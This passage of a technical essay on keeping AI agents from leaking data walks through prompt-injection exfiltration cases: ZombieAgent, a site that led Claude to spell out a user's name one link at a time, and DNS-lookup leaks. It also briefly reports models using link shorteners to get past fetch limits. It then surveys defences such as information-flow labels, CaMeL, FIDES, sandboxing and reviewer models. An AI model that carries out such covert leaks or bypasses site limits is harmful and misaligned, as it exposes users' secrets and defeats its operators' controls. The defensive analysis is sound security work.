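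ZombieAgent, an attack that the security company Radware published in January 2026, did the same to ChatGPT. After an earlier attack called ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given, so it could no longer attach a user's data to a link. In ZombieAgent, the attacker sent an email containing a ready-made address for every letter and digit, plus one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with the inbox, it read the email, found the private data and opened the matching addresses one after another. OpenAI's rule allowed this because ChatGPT didn't change any of the addresses.

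To keep the characters in order, Radware also prepared separate addresses for each position in the message, much like the sets of files in the download-count example. The requests came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so nothing on the user's machine could have blocked them.

Radware also found that a shared file could make the leak last by adding instructions to ChatGPT's memory, which the product keeps between conversations. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task before answering each new message, so *k* in the formula would keep growing for as long as the person used ChatGPT. A limit on each conversation would only slow the leak.

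Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the address already appears in a public index or the user supplied it.

### When each page offers the next set of links

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned (Willison, 2026). This reliably blocked instructions to attach private data to a link. But the rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already fetched, so that it could browse sites with more than one page.

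Paul built a fake coffee-shop site to exploit the exception. The site told Claude to identify its user before continuing, by navigating to the user's name letter by letter. Each page offered links for the next letter. Claude followed them and spelled out Paul's name, employer and home city from its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it in a browser would have found nothing wrong.

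Dyb applies the same formula to this attack. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request carried up to log₂(27) ≈ 4.75 bits. Claude needed about 30 requests, or roughly 143 bits, to send all three facts. *N* is the number of choices at each step, not the number of addresses on the site, which was practically unlimited. Adding more pages would have let Claude spell longer words, but each request would not have carried more data.

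Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. As a result, Claude can't move through a site unless a search returns each page or the user supplies its address.

Models sometimes get around such limits without an attacker's help. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had used link shorteners to get past restrictions on fetching. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) covers the wider pattern of bypassing site limits.

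### Leaking through name lookups

A 2025 flaw in Claude Code let data leak through an even less conspicuous kind of request, the DNS lookup that precedes a connection. The lookup eventually reaches a server run by whoever owns the domain. If an attacker owns the domain, the agent can put data in the first part of the host name, and the attacker's server receives the data even if the site doesn't exist and the agent never connects to it.

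Some commands that Claude Code ran without asking could make such lookups. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* showed that hidden instructions in a file could get the agent to read API keys from the developer's machine and send them out this way. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an overly broad allowlist of safe commands. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4 in early June 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix.

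A DNS lookup can carry much more data than a request for a prepared page. One section of a host name can hold up to 63 characters, which is enough for the whole 40-character token after encoding. An egress proxy that checks web requests but not DNS lookups would miss the leak. Vercel's firewall would catch it because it checks both.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule for the links that ChatGPT may open without asking. The company had considered a list of trusted sites but found two problems. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end at an attacker's site. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

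OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already recorded an address, ChatGPT can open it automatically. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The reasoning is that an address published before the conversation began can't have the user's private data written into it. This is true, and the rule prevents the largest leaks because an agent can no longer make up an address that contains an entire document. It would also stop ZombieAgent in its original form, unless the crawler had already found the attacker's list of addresses.

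But an agent can still leak new data through old addresses by choosing which ones to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a moderately large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for the letters and digits. The blog's owner only has to tell the agent which page stands for which character. Embrace The Red described this one-address-per-letter trick in 2023, and says that OpenAI's technical paper on the new rule acknowledges it. If a site has thousands of indexed pages, each could stand for a whole word.

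Embrace The Red suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second request never reaches the server. The benefit depends on the size of the attacker's site. If the agent can visit each of 36 pages only once, the order of its visits can carry at most about 138 bits, so the token wouldn't fit in one session. With 64 pages, the maximum is about 296 bits, and the token takes 46 requests instead of 40. With thousands of pages, the ban would hardly matter.

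The rule covers only the features that apply it, and some of ChatGPT's apps lacked an earlier version of the check. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the company now applies the rule to browsing and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. A public index also won't contain a company's internal pages or a link made for one person, so people who work with those will probably see more warnings.

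OpenAI says the rule is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself, and that it doesn't make the page's content trustworthy. For preventing such leaks, the rule is clearly better than a list of domains. An agent that could have sent a whole file in one request can send only a few bits at a time, which is slow enough for other controls to have a chance of catching the leak.

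The developer could do something similar for the bug-fixing agent by permitting only the pages in the documentation site's published index. The agent could still leak the token through its choice of pages, but the attacker would need to see the site's logs or a public visit count.

### How much of the machine an agent can read

All of these leaks begin with something the agent was allowed to read. By default, coding sandboxes limit reading only loosely and put most of their restrictions on writing. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read the folders where developers usually keep their login keys and Amazon cloud credentials. Anthropic notes that these commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, including any secrets. As of early 2026, Cursor's sandbox also let the agent read far beyond the open project while confining its writes.

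Products that run the agent in a separate container or virtual machine usually start from a smaller set of files. OpenHands and Devin (a coding agent sold as a cloud service) put the agent in a container with the project and its tools, so a credential on the developer's laptop isn't in the container unless someone copies or connects it. GitHub's cloud-based coding agent doesn't run on the developer's computer either. Aider, by contrast, has no sandbox and can read whatever its user can.

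Developers have good reasons to allow broad reads. Compilers and test tools need libraries and settings from all over the machine, and blocking too much causes failures that are hard to explain. Reads also can't delete or damage anything. Those reasons would be enough if accidents were the only concern, but the data may not stay where the agent read it.

In the bug-fixing job, the defaults may still let the agent read the token after the developer moves it from the project folder to a settings file in the home folder. The developer has to deny access to the new location as well, which in Claude Code takes both a sandbox setting and a permission rule. Other settings remove credentials from the environment variables that commands receive.

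Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach is worthwhile even where the network rules are strict, because limiting requests only slows a leak. A secret the agent never reads can't leak through any of its channels, including those nobody has thought of.

### Demonstrations and actual thefts

CamoLeak, ZombieAgent and the coffee-shop site were all demonstrations that researchers built, reported to the companies and published after a fix. Paul targeted his own data. Researchers also reported the two Claude Code flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked known exploitation as "none" for both, in August 2025 for the name lookups and in June 2026 for the download counts (MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316*, 2026).

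However, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that data theft had already occurred before OpenAI's fix. But an AI system wrote the summary, which names no victim, and Radware's own account describes only its demonstrations. The summary most likely presents what the attack could do as something that had already happened.

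There is no well-documented case of a criminal stealing data from an agent through a series of permitted reads, but this is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* observed in 1973 that when a program leaks a customer's confidential data, there is generally no sign of it. The log of a successful theft would show an agent opening approved pages, and few organizations would have a reason to examine it.

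Attackers may also have had little need to leak data piece by piece. When an agent can upload a whole file to an approved site, as Claude Cowork could, an attacker has no reason to extract it one letter at a time. CamoLeak and ZombieAgent both appeared after a company had closed an easier route, and more attackers may turn to slow leaks as operators close the remaining easier routes.

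## Rules that follow the data instead of the request

An allowlist lets the agent leak the token across forty permitted requests because the harness checks each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. The simplest fix is a rule that depends on what the agent has already done.

### Rules with memory

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state and transitions, which give the next state for each step allowed in the current state. A monitor tracks the state as the program runs and stops the program at any step that has no transition from that state. An ordinary allowlist is an automaton with only one state, so earlier steps don't affect what it allows.

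Schneider's example rule forbids a program from sending anything after it reads a file. The rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The program starts in "no file read", where it may do anything, and moves to "file read" when it reads a file. It may then read more files, but this state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send.

In the bug-fixing job, this rule would stop the slow leak at its first request, but it would also block most of the job. The agent begins by reading the failing test file, and after that it can't look up a function on the documentation site, install a missing package or push the finished fix. It could read the documentation first, but it doesn't know which pages it needs until it has seen the code.

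A narrower version changes state only when the agent reads the configuration file that holds the token. The job doesn't need that file, so the rule should rarely interfere with the work. But a text search across the project folder opens every file, so an agent looking for a function's name could lose network access for the rest of the session. The test suite can also open the file without naming it in a command, so the sandbox would have to report file reads to the monitor.

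The narrower rule also doesn't track copies. If a test writes the token into a log file, the agent can read the log and send the token in the next session, because that session begins in the starting state.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data. The harness labels each file and message by secrecy, origin or both. It labels every result based on the labels of its inputs, and checks the label before any data leaves the sandbox.

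*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes how labels should combine. A result's label must be at least as strict as each input's label. Otherwise, a program that may not publish a secret number could add zero to it and publish the sum. The label should also be no stricter than this requires. Labels that combine this way form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a single least strict label at or above both.

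One practical secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. When the harness combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result. The harness may send *x* to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them may read it:

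readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

allow(send *x* to *R*) ⇔ *R* ⊆ readers(*x*)

Suppose the developer's whole team may read the source code, but only the developer and the team's manager may read a customer's complaint. A summary of both may then go only to those two. Labels for origin list who could have influenced the data, and this list grows as inputs are combined, while the list of permitted readers shrinks. If a stranger could have written any of the inputs, a stranger could have influenced the result.

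These rules would block several of the leaks described earlier. Encoding the token as emoji wouldn't help an attacker, because the emoji would inherit the token's label and the harness wouldn't have to recognise the token in the text. The slow leak would also fail, provided the harness treats a page address as data sent to the site's owner. An address the agent chose after reading the token inherits the token's label, and the owner isn't allowed to read the token, so the harness would block the first request.

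Language models make labelling harder because a model computes each word from its whole context, whereas an ordinary program computes each value from identifiable inputs. The safe choice is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. After the model reads one secret file and one web page, all its output counts as both secret and untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES try to avoid this by keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the work.

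### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe its parts. Suppose a user asks it to find a function's new name in the online documentation and update the code:

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the page, gets the new name from it and edits the file. This model never reads the page.
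2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and stores the page in a variable, with a label for its source.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the name as a value.
4. The interpreter carries the labels through each operation. Before each tool call, it checks the labels of the arguments against a policy.
5. If the program fails, the privileged model receives a censored error message and writes another version.

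Hidden instructions on the page could make the quarantined model return a wrong name, but they couldn't add a step that uploads the token, because the program was written before any model read the page.

Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging app Slack. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's headline result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

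None of the four settings involves programming, where it is especially hard to plan before reading because an agent can't plan a bug fix until it has seen the bug.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES lets its planning model see tool results as they arrive, unless they would make the label on its context stricter. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and, if there is one, to put the meeting in the calendar:

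1. The harness fetches the emails. Their text is untrusted and the context is still trusted, so the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. It restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. A single yes or no can hardly carry hidden instructions, so the policy may allow the planner to continue.
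4. The separate model extracts the meeting's details in a fixed format, and the harness stores them in another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable. The harness checks the labels, fills in the details and makes the call.

FIDES can enforce two policies at the last step. The first permits consequential actions only if no untrusted data influenced them. The second permits sending data only to people allowed to read it, which doesn't prevent prompt injection but limits what an injected instruction can leak.

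In AgentDojo tests with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded three apparent successes that they considered misjudged. However, they had marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attacks would come from.

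The security checks reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and about 42% with them. FIDES, which adds hidden variables to the same checks, completed about 50%. Stronger models handle the variables better. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

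The published tests cover only part of the design. They leave out the restricted yes-or-no answers, and they cover hiding untrusted data but not secret data.

### LACUNA and other successors

Several systems from 2026 check the agent's code before it runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a program contains placeholders. Each placeholder has a task in plain English and the type of result the program needs, such as a number or a list. When execution reaches a placeholder, a model writes Scala code for it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program. If any part fails, none of it runs, and the model gets the error messages and tries again.

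The compiler can also track capabilities, which Hardy defines as references that grant the right to use something. Code can open a network connection only if the developer has given it that capability. Secret data is kept in a wrapper called `Classified`. Only functions that hold no capabilities can be applied to the data, and their results stay in the wrapper. If the token were in one of these wrappers, the model could write code to check its length, but that code couldn't print the result or send it anywhere.

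The wrapper comes from TACIT, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Unlike CaMeL, TACIT doesn't need separate models for planning and reading. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also relaxes that separation. It lets a subagent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, but restricts them once the subagent has read the data.

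LACUNA's checks apply only within the language, so they don't cover a separate program that the agent starts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a compiler mode that forbids starting one. But a coding agent has to run the test suite, so the developer would need to supply a trusted function that runs it inside a sandbox.

### Where the results stand

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, and reran CaMeL alongside it on the banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all four settings through an adapter. The table shows both sets of results next to those that Zhao and colleagues report for the model o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues' figures for CaMeL and TACIT come from those systems' own papers. TypeGuard is the implementation of *Language-Based Agent Control*.

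| System | Settings | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | Banking | 1 of 240 | 66.7% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | Banking | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori | Banking | 2 of 432 | 75% | Garby and colleagues |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 0 of 105 | 38.1% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL, through an adapter | All four | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |
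| CaMeL | All four | 1 of 949 | 62.5% to 81.4%, by setting | Zhao and colleagues |
| TACIT | All four | 1 of 949 | 47.6% to 68.6%, by setting | Zhao and colleagues |
| LACUNA | All four | 1 of 949 | 49.5% to 71.4%, by setting | Zhao and colleagues |

Almost no attacks succeed against any of these systems, but CaMeL's task completion ranges from about 30% to 81%. The tests used different models and configurations, so no single figure shows how much CaMeL reduces task completion in general. Garby and colleagues' comparison gives the clearest evidence about the policy checks because it changed only those. Completion fell by nearly half with the checks on. The comparison covers 16 tasks, each run three times, which is too few to show that Randori outperforms CaMeL without checks.

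LACUNA isn't clearly better than CaMeL. With o4-mini-high, it completed slightly more banking tasks but far fewer workspace tasks (55.5% against 81.4%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven attacks succeeded against LACUNA and none against CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of customer-service conversations, LACUNA solved 76% of tasks, while an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which overstates LACUNA's performance.

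Labels also explain less of the low attack counts than they seem to. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool that the agent's plan never calls, so planning before reading stops it without any label check. Newer models also resist many of the benchmark's attacks unaided. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that, against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the standard attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time and attacks generated to be stronger succeeded 1.8% of the time. Newer models are still not safe against a determined attacker. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

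Attacks that forge data are a harder test. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used fake separators in untrusted text to make CaMeL's quarantined model extract the wrong values. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% against CaMeL without label tracking and 23.1% with its normal tracking. A strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's decisions, stopped them all. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

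*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 2,240 attacked runs, of which 1,640 still completed the user's task. However, its undefended agent completed only 9 of 120 tasks securely even without an attack, so the improvement over that baseline means little.

### Disclosure budgets

Label checks either permit a flow or refuse it. A disclosure budget instead lets a limited amount of restricted information out over a whole session or period. Its theory is quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by how much it reduces an outsider's uncertainty about the secret. If *S* is the secret, *O* is everything the outsider observes and *H* is uncertainty in bits, then:

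leak = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* given *O*) ≤ log₂(number of possible observations)

The right-hand side is the limit that gave six bits for a choice among 64 pages. To enforce a budget of *B* bits, the harness charges each outgoing action the most it could reveal, *c*, and refuses any action that would take the total over the budget:

allow(action *i*) ⇔ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ᵢ ≤ *B*

This is a security automaton whose state is a running total. The earlier cap of ten requests, each for one of 64 pages, is a budget of 60 bits.

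Free text uses up the budget much faster. A 200-character message in an alphabet of 64 characters could carry 1,200 bits, five times as much as the token. The message may reveal nothing about the token, but the harness can't determine that from the message's length. Measuring the real leak would require knowing what the agent would have written with a different token. A tester could rerun the agent with many fake tokens and compare the messages, but models vary their wording at random, and hidden instructions could make the agent leak only in circumstances the tester didn't try.

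Budgets are therefore more practical for narrow outputs, such as yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed menu. They also work better alongside labels, because the harness could then count only actions that a label check would otherwise refuse. A push to the company's private repository, for example, needn't count against the budget, since it goes to people who are allowed to read the code.

FIDES has part of this mechanism. Its labels can include a value's type, ranked by how much information it can carry, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text. But combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, and FIDES keeps no running total. An agent could therefore release the 240-bit token in 240 answers that each seem harmless. A budget has to add up the bits released and keep the total across sessions.

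*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes "soft" labels, which would estimate how much information each output carries about each labelled input. These labels would work well with a budget, but someone still has to make the estimates. A budget, like a cap on requests, also can't protect very short secrets.

### When labels spread to everything

Labels tend to get stricter as an agent works, because each new input can add restrictions and ordinary processing never removes them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion. Eventually every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

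FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read. In the bug-fixing job, the test suite can read the whole project folder, including the token, so its output counts as secret even if the tests never open the configuration file. Once the agent reads that output to check its fix, everything it writes counts as secret too. If the developer moves the token to a place the tests can't read, the test output no longer gets the token's label.

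When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to the ordinary agent, its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, because a single untrusted message restricted everything that followed. The rate for FIDES, which hides such messages in variables, fell from 63.8% to 47.6%.

Finer labels would help, but a model's free text is hard to divide. A paragraph that summarizes five documents may contain something from each, and no reliable method can trace each phrase to its source. Costa and colleagues describe, but didn't use, an approach that works out which messages influenced a response and generates it again from only those. The new response then needs only those messages' labels.

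FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), keeps a list of every record the agent has seen. Before a message leaves, a model checks it against those records for exact copies, paraphrases and coded references. This lets through messages that a strict label would block, but preventing leaks now depends on the judgement of a model that an attacker can try to fool.

### Deciding what may be released

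Some useful work requires sending out restricted data. Programmers often paste obscure error messages into a documentation site's search box. If the message came from private code, a strict label check would block the search unless someone made an exception for all error messages or for that one. Security researchers call such an exception declassification when it relaxes secrecy, and endorsement when it treats untrusted data as trusted.

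Randori lets the planning model write endorsements into its program before the model sees any untrusted data. Removing endorsements lowered the completion rate in attack-free runs from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. But both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent was supposed to follow the file, and a label for the file's source couldn't show whether the bill was genuine.

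Asking the user about each exception would bring back approval fatigue. Costa and colleagues describe a more limited option, in which the harness permits an otherwise forbidden disclosure only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The bug-fixing agent could then search for an error message while working from the developer's request and the company's own code, but not after reading a stranger's web page. This protects against hidden instructions but not against the model's own careless choices.

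### Leaks through the path not taken

Labels work well for tracking data that a program copies from one place to another, but they can miss information that the program reveals through which steps it runs. Denning calls this an implicit flow and illustrates it with a short program by Fenton. The program has a secret value *a*, which is true or false, and two public values, *b* and *c*, which both start as false. If *a* is false, the program sets *c* to true. Then, if *c* is false, it sets *b* to true.

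| Secret *a* | *c* after the first step | *b* after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| True | False, still labelled public | True, labelled public |
| False | True, now labelled secret | False, still labelled public |

Either way, *b* ends up equal to the secret but keeps its public label. The harness raises the label on *c* only when the program changes *c*, so it misses the leak, which happens when *c* stays the same. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL half a century later. A compiler can close the gap by raising the label whichever path the program takes, but that restricts even more data.

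CaMeL's retries leak in another way. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. The code that starts the next attempt runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so nothing limits how many bits leak in total. An attack could recover a whole secret this way, and the token would take at least 240 attempts. Denning described a similar leak in 1976, in which a program could cause as many security violations as the value of a secret number, and its owner could read the number from the log.

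FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes along directly. It isn't designed to stop implicit flows, so an outsider who sees the order of the agent's tool calls may still learn something from its decisions. FIDES also doesn't model timing.

### Noninterference

The stronger guarantee is noninterference, which means that secret inputs do not change what an outsider sees. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, traces the idea to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. For every public input *p* and any two possible secrets *s* and *s*′:

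view(*p*, *s*) = view(*p*, *s*′)

Language models respond partly at random, so an agent's probability of producing any given sequence of visible actions must be the same whatever the secret is.

Checking a single run cannot establish whether an agent's requests reveal anything about a secret token. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened page 17 of the documentation. That visit reveals something about the token only if a different token would have led the agent to open a different page. The log is the same either way, because it records only what the agent did with the token it had.

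Schneider generalizes the argument. In the collection of all conceivable runs, every token occurs with every choice of page, so the page reveals nothing. If we remove runs until each token occurs with only one page, the page reveals the token. Every remaining run was also in the harmless collection, so a monitor that accepts or rejects runs one at a time can't permit the first collection and forbid the second.

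A monitor can still prevent such flows by enforcing a stricter rule, but that rule also stops harmless runs. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference for FIDES and rejected it as too restrictive. They write that in practice it would forbid publicly visible actions after any tool call that might read a secret. This restriction is close to Schneider's two-state rule.

The alternative is to prove a property of every possible run in advance. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a compiler check that can prove a program's public results don't depend on its secret inputs. An agent writes its code during the run, so Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language their agents use. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. As long as a program contains no endorsements, it can't break the guarantee, even if an attacker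 fully controls the model that wrote it.

Like most such guarantees, the theorem does not rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes. It also assumes that the developer has labelled every data source correctly and put a check on every tool that can send data out. If the developer labels the configuration file as public, an agent can publish the token in it without violating the theorem.

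## Combining lists with other controls

Most developers won't label every file and tool just to fix one bug. They can still combine lists with simpler controls, provided the controls don't all fail for the same reason.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a deceived employee pasted a malicious prompt from an email, and the model leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Every attempt used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails. The model's defences failed because the employee had pasted the prompt, and a request for approval would have gone to the same employee. Anthropic concluded that only a network rule or a file boundary could have stopped the theft.

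### A boundary below the harness

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory. The operating system should block network connections except to known destinations, and block writes outside the project folder. The agent should also be unable to change its own configuration files, even if they are inside the project and the user approves. That last control would have stopped the escape from Cursor's sandbox through a hook file.

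If these limits hold, NVIDIA considers command blocklists redundant, though still useful in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox. It also recommends blocking reads outside the project and giving the sandbox its own kernel. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine.

This kind of boundary also reduces interruptions. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. Both are vendor figures, and they measure convenience rather than harm prevented.

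Virtual machines also have drawbacks. Claude Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside one, and any failure at startup left the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve its event logs afterwards, but they can't monitor it live.

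### Secrets the agent never holds

Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, so code in the virtual machine can steal only a limited session token. Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison (2026) describes, gives programs in the sandbox a meaningless placeholder instead of the API key. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only on requests to the host the developer named, so an attacker who copies the placeholder can't use it anywhere else.

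NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate service.

Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents its theft, but hidden instructions can still get the agent to misuse it, because the proxy will attach the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. The key therefore also needs narrow permissions. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

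### Permissions that end with the task

A permission can be reasonable for one job and dangerous for the next. PORTICO, the research system, automatically withdraws each permission when its subtask ends. NVIDIA advises never storing an approval for an action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. If a user once lets the agent edit the shell's startup file for a good reason, a stored approval lets an attacker plant code there later without another approval prompt.

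Asking a person for approval every time brings back approval fatigue, so NVIDIA tries to ask less often. An organization's blocklist covers the most sensitive files, and no user can override it. The agent can work freely inside the project folder, a short allowlist covers known exceptions, and a person decides whether to approve anything else. This depends on the project folder containing nothing that would cause serious harm if lost or leaked.

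### Letting a model approve

Claude Code and Codex can also send doubtful actions to a second model for review instead of to a person. In Claude Code, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages because either could mislead the reviewing model into a bad decision.

Codex's reviewer judges requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

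*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently measured far higher error rates than the vendors did.

| Reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions tested | Share approved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic (vendor) |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | Anthropic (vendor) |
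| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% | Anthropic (vendor) |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues (vendor) |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues (vendor) |
| Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | Yang and colleagues |

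Anthropic also reports that its reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. Yang and colleagues found that the three reviewers blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions on their operations tasks.

Much of the gap comes from the test cases, because Yang and colleagues used a benchmark with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, but the answer key permits deleting only that user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person might have approved many of them too.

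But real requests are also vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, such as by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming the environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the share approved fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger reviewer had no such effect on Codex or Qwen Code. The statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a hurried developer's would be. But writing a sentence about scope takes almost no effort, and it seems to help the agent as much as the reviewer.

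A precise request can't help when a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a reviewer that first runs the command in a sandbox and reads a short report of its effects. In one case, the user asked for a database update, but the update script also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the script, although the report showed that the database had shrunk. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. A trial run presumably works less well for commands that act on remote systems.

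Deliberate attacks are harder to assess. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its models in auto mode. However, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the reviewer off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's reviewer reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. According to Willison, Claude unpacked a downloaded archive and ran a program that silently loaded the attacker's file from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the malicious process, but the reviewer blocked the cleanup command. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed the case as informative, on the grounds that the real boundary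 is operating-system isolation and control of outgoing traffic.

### Keeping private data away from strangers' text

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. Instructions hidden in the content can direct the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack.

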